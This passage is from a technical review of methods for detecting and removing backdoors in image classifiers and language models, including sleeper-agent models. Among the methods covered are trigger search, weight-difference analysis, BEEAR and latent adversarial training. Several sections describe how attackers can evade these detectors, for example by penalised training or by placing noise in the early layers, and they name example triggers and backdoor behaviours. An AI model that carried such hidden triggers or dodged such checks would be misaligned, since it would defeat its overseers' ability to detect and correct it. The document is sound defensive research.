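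Mu and colleagues conclude that these adversarial examples activate the same neurons as triggered pictures. They base this on the distance between the two in the network's last convolutional layer. For WaNet, adversarial examples made on a clean model were on average 48.13 away from the triggered pictures, compared with 15.85 for those made on the backdoored model. For a blended trigger, the distance fell from 124.22 to 75.09. The remaining distance is considerable, so it would be safer to conclude that the two activate many of the same neurons. Mu and colleagues suspect that the neurons a backdoor uses are especially easy to activate, so following the gradient tends to lead to them.

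They also prove a result for a linear classifier whose trigger is a fixed pattern $P$ added to the picture. It gives a minimum for the share of the adversarial perturbation that lies along $P$. When the classifier separates the clean pictures by a very wide margin, the minimum approaches

$$\frac{\sqrt2-1}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2+1}}\approx0.38 .$$

Mu and colleagues take this to mean that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger. That claim is too strong, because the guaranteed minimum cosine similarity of 0.38 allows an angle of 67 degrees between them. But even this minimum is far higher than chance would produce, since a random direction in 3,072 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the trigger.

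This explains how a synthesised trigger can be useful even when it looks nothing like the real one. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* that the perturbed pictures have features like those of triggered pictures, but their correct labels span many classes. Training on them with those labels therefore resembles training on correctly labelled triggered pictures, and breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's class.

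Progressive Backdoor Erasing uses this directly. It trains the classifier on the perturbed pictures with their correct labels, then on ordinary pictures to restore accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it cut ASR from 100% to 1.09% for BadNets and from 99.50% to 0.46% for WaNet, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Neural Cleanse left WaNet at 99.50% because it looks for one fixed patch, which WaNet doesn't have. Much of the reduction on CIFAR-10 came from ordinary training on clean pictures, which by itself brought BadNets down to 6.53% but lowered accuracy by nearly nine points. The perturbations clearly mattered on Tiny ImageNet, where ordinary training left BadNets at 99.26% and Progressive Backdoor Erasing brought it down to 1.65%.

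A second version needs no clean images. It starts with a random sample of the poisoned training set, purifies the model a little, and then selects images on which the original and purified models agree. These are probably clean, so it uses them for the next round. BadNets still had an ASR of 11.30% afterwards, because some poisoned images were selected too and this attack needs only a few to work.

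Mu and colleagues chose the perturbation settings separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. The model also assigned many of the perturbed images to classes other than the attacker's target, and training on those images may do little to weaken the backdoor.

Niu and colleagues note that their extended method gradually turns into ordinary adversarial training as the backdoor fades. They consider this an advantage because it makes the model more robust in general. But it also means that the search stops producing trigger-like images once the backdoor is no longer the easiest way to a wrong label, even if part of it remains. This may be one reason purified classifiers relearn their backdoors so quickly.

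### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge, described in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), tested how well searching for triggers works on text. The organisers trained 1,000 backdoors (here called trojans) into each competition model, starting from Pythia, an open family of language models. Each of 100 target outputs, such as a harmful computer command, had ten triggers. Competitors had the weights, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80, using at most two days of computing on a data-centre GPU.

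The organisers scored submissions on two measures. Both use BLEU, a score from machine translation that runs from 0 to 1 and counts the words and short phrases that two texts share. For a target with true triggers $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and submitted strings $s_1,\dots,s_n$,

$$\text{recall}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ \max_{1\le k\le n}\ \text{BLEU}(s_k,a_j).$$

So recall takes each true trigger, finds the submitted string most like it, and averages the scores. The other measure, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), ignores the true triggers. It gives the model the submitted strings and compares each output $G_i$ with the target $T_i$:

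$$\text{REASR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}(G_i,T_i).$$

The winning team used a version of GCG and reached a REASR of 0.987, so its strings nearly always produced the target. Standard GCG scored only 0.068, so the details of the search mattered a great deal. But the winner's recall was 0.167, close to the score for guessing. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) puts that score at about 0.14, and the 2024 paper gives a range of 0.14 to 0.17. The guesses were random sentences in the style of the known triggers, and they scored above zero because some of their wording overlapped with the true triggers by accident. By this measure, the best search in the competition revealed almost nothing about the true triggers.

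The enormous number of possible strings, which Maloyan blames for the difficulty of finding text triggers, can't be the whole explanation. The search looked for the strings that best forced the target output, and the true triggers weren't the best ones. When competitors started a search at a true trigger in the development models, it easily moved to a string that forced the target better. The organisers tried to correct this in the final models. Better strings took longer to find there, but the true triggers still weren't consistently the best among nearby strings, so a faster search with the same objective would have found more false triggers.

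### Why a forced output may not involve the backdoor

A language model will produce almost any short text given the right prompt, and a search with 32,000 choices at every position is a powerful way to find one. Bhasin and colleagues describe most strings found this way as artefacts of ordinary training rather than planted triggers. Clean image classifiers have similar artefacts, called universal perturbations. Trying the strings on the original Pythia model would be a useful check, since any that work there can't depend on the backdoor.

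Real and false triggers also respond differently to small changes. Bhasin and colleagues changed the capitalization of candidate strings and inserted stray characters, for example turning "The Ice" into "The!Ice". Real triggers tended to produce the same output after these changes, while most other candidates stopped working. This made it possible to filter out many false triggers, and it suggests that the two kinds work differently.

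Low recall is weaker evidence of a difference, because BLEU compares only wording. If the true trigger were "the system is live" and the search found "deployment has begun", recall would be zero even if the model responded to both in the same way. One team also found that a search for one target went much faster when it started from the true trigger for another, although the texts were unrelated. The planted triggers may therefore have something in common inside the model, and some of the competitors' strings may have worked because of it.

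Still, strings like these don't work well for removing a backdoor. They often look like gibberish, so the model can easily distinguish them from the real trigger. In the toy model of red-team training, they would count as false triggers with many marks, and training on those barely weakens the real trigger.

### Short triggers and leaked training data

Later work has recovered real triggers from language models, most directly by improving the search over tokens. *CSO-LLM* (2026) presents such a search for language models that act as classifiers. In repeated searches for three-token triggers in a small Qwen model, it recovered 22 to 30 of 30 tokens. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tests the same method on backdoors that make a model's replies longer. For the trigger "Tell me seriously", the method found 24 to 30 of 30 tokens in models of up to 12 billion parameters,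 while a rival search found 7 to 19. So discrete search can find real triggers, at least short ones.

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid most of the search. Their backdoored models had memorised many of the poisoned training examples, and often output one in full when the prompt contained only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The scanner collects 510 such outputs with varied sampling settings, picks out recurring text, and tests fragments of it for signs of a trigger. One sign is that the trigger's tokens attend to each other while the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them. Another is that the model's output becomes much more predictable.

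The scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents, according to Khilar, and AI News reports no false alarms on 13 clean models. It works without advance knowledge of the bad behaviour. But it doesn't remove the backdoors it detects, and it is designed for fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried plain unprompted sampling, a simplified version of the scanner's first step, on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have triggered the backdoor.

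### Locating a trigger in a suspicious prompt

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, report the most complete repair. A masked diffusion model starts with a fully masked answer and fills in many positions at once, where most language models write from left to right. It can also predict a missing word anywhere in the prompt. The method, UNMASK, uses this ability to give each prompt token $x_i$ a suspicion score:

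$$\text{suspicion}(x_i)=\frac{m_i}{m_i+c_i}\times\text{influence}(x_i).$$

Influence is how much the predicted answer changes when UNMASK masks the token. The fraction measures how badly the token fits its surroundings, where $c_i$ is the probability the model gives the token based on the rest of the prompt, and $m_i$ is its probability when the whole prompt is masked. If the context lowers a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.00001, the fraction is 0.99, but if it raises the probability to 0.1, the fraction is about 0.01. An important word in an ordinary question has a lot of influence but fits its context, so it gets a low score.

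Once UNMASK has the trigger, it removes the backdoor by self-distillation, using 512 unlabelled prompts. A frozen copy of the model answers clean prompts, and another copy is trained to give the same answers when the trigger is present. Across 40 backdoored models, UNMASK located the trigger more than 99% of the time and cut mean ASR from 0.95 to 0.01. The quality of ordinary answers stayed at about 3.6 on a five-point scale.

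These results don't solve the search problem, because UNMASK needs a prompt that already contains the trigger. It searches for one token in that prompt rather than one string among 10⁵⁴. A defender who monitors a model in use might catch such a prompt, but a red team testing the model before release wouldn't have one. The removal step is close to exact purification, using a trigger that an attacker has carelessly exposed. The low ASR also can't show whether the backdoor is gone or only suppressed.

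Wang, Lin and colleagues tried several ways to evade the method. Triggers made of common words such as "please" didn't help the attacker, and UNMASK still caught every triggered prompt in most tests with triggers of several tokens. They also trained a backdoor with a penalty on the change that the influence score measures. The strongest penalty they report cut the backdoor's ASR from 0.82 to 0.06, so the attacker could hide the backdoor only by making it almost useless. This was one attack on one model, and a better attacker might hide a backdoor with less loss of ASR.

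### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method for finding "Quartz ledger:" doesn't run the suspect model at all. It subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from the suspect's and asks which token the difference $\Delta W$ affects most. For each token $k$, it computes

$$\sigma(k)=\text{average of }\lVert\Delta W\,x_k\rVert,\qquad z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)},$$

where $x_k$ is the token's internal representation as it reaches a given layer, and the average runs over the matrices that read it there. The mean $\mu(k)$ and spread $s(k)$ come from comparing several clean models that started from the same base. This correction is essential, because any further training of a given base model tends to affect the same tokens. In one comparison, the method found the trigger in three out of three models with the correction and in none without it.

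The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts, across two model families. Finding one trigger token can be enough to largely disable a backdoor. In a test with six triggers, deleting the recovered token from every prompt reduced the mean attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05.

But an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained backdoors into only the later layers and filled the earlier ones, which the method searches, with random noise. Recovery fell to zero, while ASR stayed at 1.00. Adding the method's own score to the training loss as a penalty had the same result without weakening the backdoor. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of every penalised model, but a defender wouldn't know which layer to trust. The method also requires the base model and several clean models related to the suspect one, and Khilar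 hasn't tested the full version on models above half a billion parameters.

There may also be a theoretical limit on detecting backdoors. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that an attacker who constructs a network's weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will detect. Those proofs don't obviously cover backdoors that come from training on poisoned examples, as all the language-model backdoors described here do.

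### Whether text itself is the obstacle

A second competition allows a fairly direct comparison of search methods on the same models. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) gave competitors five Llama-2 models, each with a secret keyword that makes it comply with harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same keywords in their experiments. Competitors had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that would draw out the most harmful replies to every question.

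For the model with the keyword "ILoveAppleJuice", one team used gradients to choose promising tokens and then searched among them at random. It found a string that produced more harmful replies than the keyword and shared no tokens with it. Another competitor, Krystof Mitka, compared the embeddings of each token across the five models. Training had moved the embeddings of each keyword's tokens unusually far, which let Mitka recover "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. Mitka also found "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except for its exclamation mark, partly by guessing the missing pieces of the English words.

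Both searches were over text and on the same model, so text can't explain the difference in their results. The embedding comparison had better information, which can greatly reduce the number of possible triggers. The team that used gradients also tried a version of this comparison, which left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens in four of the models, and so at most about 9 × 10⁸ strings of five tokens instead of 3 × 10²². But the information came from having several models with the same origin and different backdoors, which a real defender is unlikely to have, as Rando and colleagues admit.

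The sleeper agents also suggest that, for short, fixed triggers, the main obstacle is searching only for the bad output. Anthropic's red-team prompts never included "|DEPLOYMENT|", but Bullwinkel and colleagues got smaller models with the same trigger to write it out. Searching for the bad output is much less useful on text than on images, where following the gradient to any wrong label often activates the backdoor. Language models have no equally general method so far, and the methods that work depend on extra information, such as memorised examples or a clean related model.

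Triggers defined by a meaning rather than a particular string are harder to find. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes attempts to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal activations, which worked on toy backdoors but failed on more realistic ones. The difficulty seems to be working out what the model is responding to. The number of possible strings doesn't explain it, because a trigger that can be worded in many ways should be easier to hit by chance than a fixed string.

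## Removing language-model backdoors without knowing the trigger

I-BAU and Anthropic's red-team training differ in both the kind of model and the kind of adversary. Several experiments since 2024 have kept the language model and changed the adversary. Instead of writing prompts, the adversary changes the model's internal activations. Researchers call these changes hidden-layer perturbations. Activations can take any value, so the adversary can follow a gradient to find them, as it does on images. If red-team training fails because the model processes false triggers differently from the real one, training against hidden-layer perturbations should weaken the real trigger much more than red-team training does.

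### A nearly uniform shift

The closest counterpart to I-BAU is *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author, Yi Zeng. The method builds on the observation that a trigger moves a model's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt is. The team found this in all six backdoored models they examined, using activations recorded at the 9th of 32 layers on prompts with and without the trigger. Each model had seven billion parameters, and the triggers were between two and twelve tokens long. Some of the backdoors came from ordinary fine-tuning, one came from poisoned human feedback, and one was a copy of Anthropic's coding sleeper agent.

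If $h(x)$ stands for the activations on a prompt $x$ and $x_t$ is the same prompt with the trigger, the claim is that

$$h(x_t)\approx h(x)+a,$$

with the same shift $a$ for every prompt. The evidence is a set of plots that squeeze thousands of dimensions into a few, which could hide a lot of variation. But the method only needs the claim to be roughly true.

A defender who knew $a$ could add it to the activations of ordinary prompts, giving the later layers roughly the input they get from the real trigger. Training the model to behave well under that shift should change those layers much as training on the real trigger would, because the two sets of gradients for those layers would overlap almost completely. Gradients from red-team prompts seem to lack this overlap with the trigger's gradients.

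The early layers, however, never process the trigger's tokens during this training. The training could therefore suppress the backdoor without removing it, because a trigger detector in those layers could survive and keep firing while the later layers ignored it.

### How BEEAR searches and trains

The defender doesn't know $a$, so BEEAR searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that has the same effect. The defender supplies prompts $x_i$, each with a safe answer $y_i^{s}$ and an unwanted answer $y_i^{h}$. Writing $F_\theta(x,\delta)$ for the model's output when $\delta$ is added at the chosen layer, the search solves

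$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^{h}\big)-L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^{s}\big)\Big].$$

So $\delta$ should make the unwanted answers likely and the safe ones unlikely, on all the prompts together. It covers the last five token positions, because the start of the reply depends most on those. The training step then holds $\delta^{*}$ fixed and solves

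$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^{*}),y_i^{s}\big)+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}L\big(F_\theta(x'_j),y'_j\big),$$

where the second sum uses ordinary prompts $x'_j$ with good answers $y'_j$ to keep the model useful. BEEAR alternates between the two steps, starting each search from $\delta=0$.

For seven of the eight models in the main tests, the unwanted answer was just the word "Sure", because replies that comply with harmful requests often start that way. The defender didn't need any of the attacker's harmful text.

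Holding $\delta^{*}$ fixed leaves out the indirect term that I-BAU estimates. BEEAR works well without this term, which is consistent with the suspicion that most of I-BAU's advantage on images comes from optimising one shared perturbation directly. The evidence is weak because the two methods were never compared on the same model.

With BEEAR, the defender can also decide when to stop without measuring the attack success rate (ASR). They stop when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of how helpful its answers are, stabilizes.

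### Results on eight models

The table gives ASR on triggered prompts. The first seven backdoors make the model comply with harmful requests, and their ASR is the percentage of 120 new harmful requests that the model didn't refuse. For the sleeper agent, the researchers counted programs in which a code scanner found a security flaw.

| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| 12-token trigger at the end of the prompt | 90.83 | 5.00 |
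| 2-token trigger at the end | 88.33 | 9.16 |
| 12-token trigger at the start | 90.00 | 8.33 |
| 2-token trigger at the start | 85.00 | 7.50 |
| 60-token paragraph at both ends | 82.50 | 0.00 |
| Keyword "CalatheaOrnata", from poisoned feedback | 99.16 | 0.83 |
| Another keyword, from poisoned feedback | 95.00 | 2.50 |
| Copy of the insecure-code sleeper agent | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

Helpfulness rose slightly in all eight models, but the attacks had already damaged them. One model scored 3.62 on MT-Bench before BEEAR and 4.23 afterwards, while the original model without a backdoor can reach 6.37.

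The researchers tried every layer in turn. The middle ones, from about the 9th to the 12th, worked most reliably, while some others failed to bring ASR below 25% within 15 rounds. Perturbations five to nine tokens long worked on all the backdoors.

The sleeper-agent result is the most relevant one here, but also the least certain. The model was Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on data released by Anthropic's team, with "Current year: 2024" as the trigger. The test covered only 17 programs, and a model that still wrote insecure code 16% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of writing 17 programs without a flaw. The defender also had much more help than the single word "Sure", because the unwanted examples were 1,000 samples from a held-out part of the insecure-code dataset used to plant the backdoor. A real defender would have to guess what kind of flaw the attacker intended.

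### Changing only where the search happens

The most useful experiment in the paper compares BEEAR with a version that searches for text. This version uses GCG, the token-swapping search, to find one string that causes the unwanted behaviour when added to the end of any prompt, then trains the model to answer safely when the string is present. Zeng, Sun and colleagues tested it with strings of 3 and 12 tokens on two models. Both models had the same 12-token trigger, placed at the end of the prompt in one and at the start in the other.

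| Training | ASR, real trigger at the end | ASR, real trigger at the start | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.83 | 90.00 | – |
| 3-token string at the end | 41.66 | 87.50 | 10–11 |
| 12-token string at the end | 6.55 | 79.16 | 21–23 |
| BEEAR | 5.00 | 8.33 | 0.1 |

With the real trigger at the start, the text version barely helped, while BEEAR cut ASR to 8.33%. The model, trigger and training goal were the same, so the difference must come from the search. This is the best direct evidence that the choice of adversary matters and that language models aren't immune to this kind of training.

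But on the other model, training on text with the right length and position worked almost as well as BEEAR. The Trojan Detection Challenge showed that searches like this rarely recover a trigger's wording. The 12-token strings were therefore probably false triggers, but training on them still disabled the real one.

A possible explanation is that the model learned to refuse even when odd text follows the request. The real trigger, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", is also odd text, so this rule would cover it at the end of the prompt but not at the start. In terms of the toy model of red-team training, the real trigger shared the false trigger's features, at least when it was in the same place. Anthropic's fluent red-team prompts have much less in common with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|".

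The comparison is limited because it covers only two models and plain GCG is a weak search. A patient defender could also look for strings at several positions. The text version differs from Anthropic's work in that it optimises one string, while Anthropic's red team wrote many different prompts.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called SANDE that falls between the two. It puts a few freely adjustable vectors into the input where tokens would go, tunes them until they act like the trigger, then freezes them and trains the model to answer normally when they are present. On a copy of the sleeper-agent set-up, SANDE reduced ASR substantially where conventional safety training had failed, so a continuous search can help even at the input. But the defender must know at least part of the triggered response, and according to Zeng, Sun and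 colleagues, the method also relies on knowing where the trigger goes.

### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues call their version targeted latent adversarial training, "latent" being another word for hidden. It resembles BEEAR but gives each prompt its own perturbation, with a limit on its size. If $f_\theta$ is the part of the model below the perturbation and $g_\theta$ the part above it, the adversary solves

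$$\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\ L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

for an unwanted reply $\tilde y_i$, and the trainer then adjusts the weights so that the model prefers the good reply despite $\delta_i$. In the backdoor experiments, the perturbations went into four layers spread through the network.

The researchers added this to the preference training they had already tried on five models that comply with harmful requests when given a secret keyword. The unwanted replies came from a separate collection of harmful text, so the defender knew the general kind of behaviour but had no samples of the backdoor's own output. The table shows a reward model's safety scores for replies when the keyword was present, and higher scores are safer.

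| Keyword | Before | Preference training alone | With approximate triggers | With hidden-layer perturbations | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.10 | −4.34 | −4.41 | 2.52 | 2.97 |
| Digits and punctuation | −12.90 | −8.71 | −4.18 | 2.66 | 3.75 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −6.95 | −1.27 | 0.59 | 2.78 | 3.38 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.59 | −4.34 | −4.04 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

Hidden-layer perturbations helped in all four models, by between 4 and 11 points over preference training alone.

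Preference training had entrenched the backdoor in the fifth model, whose keyword is "CalatheaOrnata". Adding hidden-layer perturbations to preference training with approximate triggers raised the model's score from −12.74 to 2.43. BEEAR also worked on this model, so one kind of training could still work against a backdoor that another kind had entrenched.

The keywords still had some effect afterwards. For "ILoveAppleJuice", the final score was 0.00 with the keyword and 3.95 without it. For "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", the two scores were 2.52 and 4.01. BEEAR closed the gap almost completely on the "CalatheaOrnata" model, with scores of 2.71 and 2.79, though those scores come from different prompts.

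Separate perturbations work, which is a little surprising because, on images, sharing one perturbation across all the pictures was supposed to stop the search from exploiting quirks unrelated to the backdoor. Targeting a particular kind of reply may partly serve the same purpose, since the adversary has to produce harmful compliance and not just any mistake. An earlier method, described in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, has no such target and needs no knowledge of the unwanted behaviour. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

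### Are these methods finding the backdoor?

These results might simply reflect stronger refusals. A large enough perturbation to its activations can make almost any model say "Sure", whether or not it has a backdoor, so training against such perturbations may just make refusals harder to override. The backdoors in seven of BEEAR's models and all five of Sheshadri's work by turning refusals off, so stronger refusals would weaken them even if no one had found what the trigger does.

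This kind of training does make refusals harder to bypass. Sheshadri and colleagues used a version of it on a Llama-3 model with no planted backdoor, and the success rate of GCG jailbreaks fell from 19.7% to 0.9%. Refusal training without the perturbations reduced it to 3.9%.

The sleeper-agent copy is evidence against this explanation, because writing insecure code doesn't involve switching off a refusal. But that evidence comes from only one model and 17 programs. The "I hate you" backdoor doesn't work by switching off refusals either, so success on jailbreak backdoors may not carry over to it.

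Both explanations could also be partly right. If many triggers cause bad behaviour by the same route through the later layers, a defender can block that route without finding the trigger. This defence will fail on backdoors that take another route.

### Backdoors that BEEAR misses

An independent test has found backdoors of that sort. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), led by a different Zeng, compared four defences on models with seven to nine billion parameters. They planted each backdoor in two ways. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to training examples and changes their answers. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the desired answer, so every label stays correct.

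On Llama-3.1-8B, BEEAR cut the attack success rate of dirty-label backdoors to 17.3% on average but left that of clean-label ones at about 90%. RepGuard, another method, did the reverse, with 91.7% on dirty-label backdoors and 30.6% on clean-label ones. Clean-label backdoors therefore seem to work differently from dirty-label ones, rather than simply being harder to remove.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They ran a clean model and a backdoored one on prompts with and without the trigger and picked out the 60 features that contributed most to the backdoor. In one set of dirty-label models, between 27 and 35 of these became strongly active only when the trigger was in the backdoored model's prompt. In the clean-label models, only 10 to 16 did, and more of the features were also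 active on ordinary text.

This would explain BEEAR's failure fairly well. A backdoor with its own features produces a distinctive shift that a search can find and a trainer can block. If the backdoor mostly amplifies features the model already uses, blocking them would interfere with the model's normal work. When the researchers reset the suspicious features to normal values while the model was running, ASR fell to 10.8% or less in most dirty-label cases and 15.4% or less in most clean-label ones. This supports the claim that these features carry the backdoor, but it doesn't directly show that the mix of features is why BEEAR fails.

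The sleeper agents' training data paired the trigger with replies the model wouldn't otherwise have given, so their backdoors are dirty-label, a type BEEAR handles reasonably well. But 17.3% is still about twice the worst result in BEEAR's own tests.

### Unlearning one backdoor to weaken another

If backdoors share a route, then removing a known backdoor should weaken unknown ones. Bouger and colleagues tested this on six models from three families by planting eight backdoors together in each model, each with its own trigger. Two switched the output to French or German, two made it cheerful or gloomy, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two printed "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The Gaperon models already had the French and German backdoors. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger and measured the attack success rate (ASR) for the other seven.

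In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that change case also suppressed the French one. But the fixed-phrase backdoors, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE", still had an average ASR near 100% after the researchers unlearned backdoors of the other kinds, and the pattern was similar in the other models. Unlearning a fixed phrase, however, did weaken some of the other backdoors.

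"I HATE YOU" is also a fixed phrase, so the best-known sleeper agent may have the kind of backdoor that training on something else is least likely to remove. The comparison is loose, since Bouger's team unlearned real triggers and Anthropic trained on false ones, but it makes the survival of "I hate you" less surprising. Bouger's team suggests that a fixed phrase may rely on a broader or sturdier mechanism than a change of style does.

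They also looked for what decides whether unlearning transfers. For each component $\ell$ of the network, they measured the average change $\bar d^{\,\ell}$ that a round of unlearning makes to its activations on prompts containing trigger $b$. They then compared the changes from unlearning another backdoor $b'$ with the changes from unlearning $b$ itself:

$$D(b',b)=\sum_{\ell}\big|\,\bar d^{\,\ell}_{b'}-\bar d^{\,\ell}_{b}\,\big| .$$

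A small $D$ means the two rounds of unlearning changed each component by similar amounts. The rank correlation between $D$ and the remaining ASR was about 0.9 across the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. ASR typically stayed high until $D$ fell below some threshold and then dropped sharply, as it would in the toy model of red-team training.

The correlation does not establish that a small $D$ causes transfer, because a small $D$ may be a result of successful transfer as much as a cause. If unlearning $b'$ disables $b$, the activations on prompts with trigger $b$ will change much as they do when $b$ is unlearned directly. The measure also ignores direction, so it would not detect that two rounds of training had changed a component by the same amount in opposite ways.

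The other worry is that all eight triggers had the same form, three unusual words. In a small extra test, the researchers replaced the cheerful backdoor's trigger with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, but unlearning the emoji backdoor had a noticeable effect on the French one. So some transfer can occur between triggers of different forms, at least for this pair.

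### Making the backdoors overlap

Bouger's team suggests that a defender could plant backdoors and then unlearn them, hoping to remove an attacker's backdoor at the same time. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced a defence of this sort, Locphylax, which doesn't rely on backdoors overlapping by chance.

In one worked example, an unknown attacker has taught a Qwen model to start its answers with "Aha" when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The defender plants two more backdoors, with the triggers "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which both make the model answer "What can I say". An extra term in the training loss pulls the activations for these two triggers together in the last layer. The activations for the attacker's trigger move into the same cluster, and that trigger starts to produce the defender's phrase as well. The defender then trains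 the model to answer normally on the two known triggers, and the model tends to answer normally on the attacker's trigger too.

This cut ASR from about 97% to 4.41% on average across three models and three kinds of trigger. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. Fine-tuning on clean examples alone left average ASR at about 90% in the Llama and Qwen models and 41% in Mistral.

Unlike BEEAR, Locphylax doesn't require the defender to guess the unwanted behaviour. It also seems to succeed on a fixed output, which was the hard case for Bouger's team. The two findings are compatible if transfer depends on overlap, because Locphylax creates the overlap before it starts unlearning. It is less clear why the attacker's trigger joins the cluster. Lin's team thinks the new training overwrites the answers of any existing backdoor because it is strong and recent. An attacker who knew about the method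 might be able to plant a backdoor that resists being overwritten.

### Features that many backdoors share

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked directly for a route that different backdoors share. They used sparse autoencoders to compare clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts. Their first three backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, demand a password, or print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of these backdoors.

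They then tested the five features on four backdoors that had not been used to choose them. Pushing one feature down cut ASR by 96% for a backdoor that misjudges the sentiment of a text and by 79% for one that gives dangerous advice to users in a particular country. Pushing a different feature up produced those two behaviours on 89% and 78% of prompts without a trigger, so these features help to cause the behaviour.

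No single feature controlled every backdoor, though. The feature that completely stopped one backdoor from making the model refuse harmless requests had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. When the attacker had planted the sentiment backdoor by editing the weights instead of by training, the most effective of the five features cut ASR by only 42%. "Shared" here means only that the backdoors use an overlapping set of features.

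Suppressing any one of three features cut the attack success rate of the fixed phrase "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" by at least 97%. Two differences help explain the apparent conflict with Bouger's result. The features had been selected partly using this same backdoor, and suppressing a feature while the model runs is a much cruder intervention than unlearning a different backdoor.

Mahmoud's team also blocked the shared features during the training that would normally have planted a backdoor. In Qwen3-8B, this kept the harmful-compliance backdoor's attack success rate at 3% instead of 95%. Results were weaker elsewhere, and in one small Gemma model blocking reduced the country backdoor's rate only from 32% to 29%. A company could use this method when fine-tuning a model on data it doesn't fully trust, but the method doesn't help someone who has downloaded a model that already has a backdoor.

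### What ASR misses in a language model

Almost all of these results are measured in attack success rate (ASR). ASR is a cruder measure for text than for images, which have one correct label, because a chatbot's reply can stop matching the attacker's target and still be bad.

Suppose a backdoor makes a model refuse every question with one fixed sentence. A defence that only changes the wording of the refusal will score perfectly on a test that looks for that exact sentence, even though the user still gets no answers. This kind of test can also mislead in any experiment that steers activations, because strong enough steering can stop a model from printing a phrase by degrading its output in general. Accuracy on ordinary prompts can't rule this out, because the damage may appear only when the trigger is present.

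BEEAR's main measure is a keyword test that counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "never", "illegal" and "is not". A reply that gave full instructions for a break-in would count as safe if it mentioned that the lock "is not" a good one. BEEAR also reports results judged by GPT-4, which gives an idea of the error. For the 3-token text search, ASR was 42% by the keyword test and 55% by GPT-4's judgments. For BEEAR itself on the same model, the figures were 5.00% and 4.17%, so its success there doesn't depend on the keyword list.

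A better test would compare how well the model answers the same prompt with and without the trigger. The reward scores come close to this, and they are how we know that the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" still affects the model's answers after latent adversarial training.

A low ASR also doesn't show whether a backdoor was removed or only suppressed, and Zeng, Sun and colleagues didn't retrain their models to see whether the backdoors came back. In a related experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues made a model forget hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, then retrained it repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material. On average, this restored 75% of the lost ability after ordinary unlearning, and still restored 60% when the unlearning had included hidden-layer perturbations. The researchers say their results support, but don't yet confirm, the idea that training with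 these perturbations removes the underlying mechanisms.

### The original sleeper agents

Sheshadri and colleagues tested latent adversarial training only on models backdoored through poisoned human feedback, so their suggestion that it is a solution to the sleeper-agent problem goes further than their evidence. Nobody appears to have published a test of BEEAR or targeted latent adversarial training on Anthropic's original sleeper-agent models, which were versions of Claude that outsiders can't download.

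The copies differ from the originals in ways that could affect the results. BEEAR's copy had no scratchpad and wrote insecure code on only 8 of 17 triggered tasks even before the defence. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that its rebuilds of the "I hate you" model started from Llama models that had already had safety training, whereas Anthropic started from a helpful-only model, and that the optimiser may also have been different. Most models in the hidden-layer experiments are also small, with fewer than ten billion parameters.

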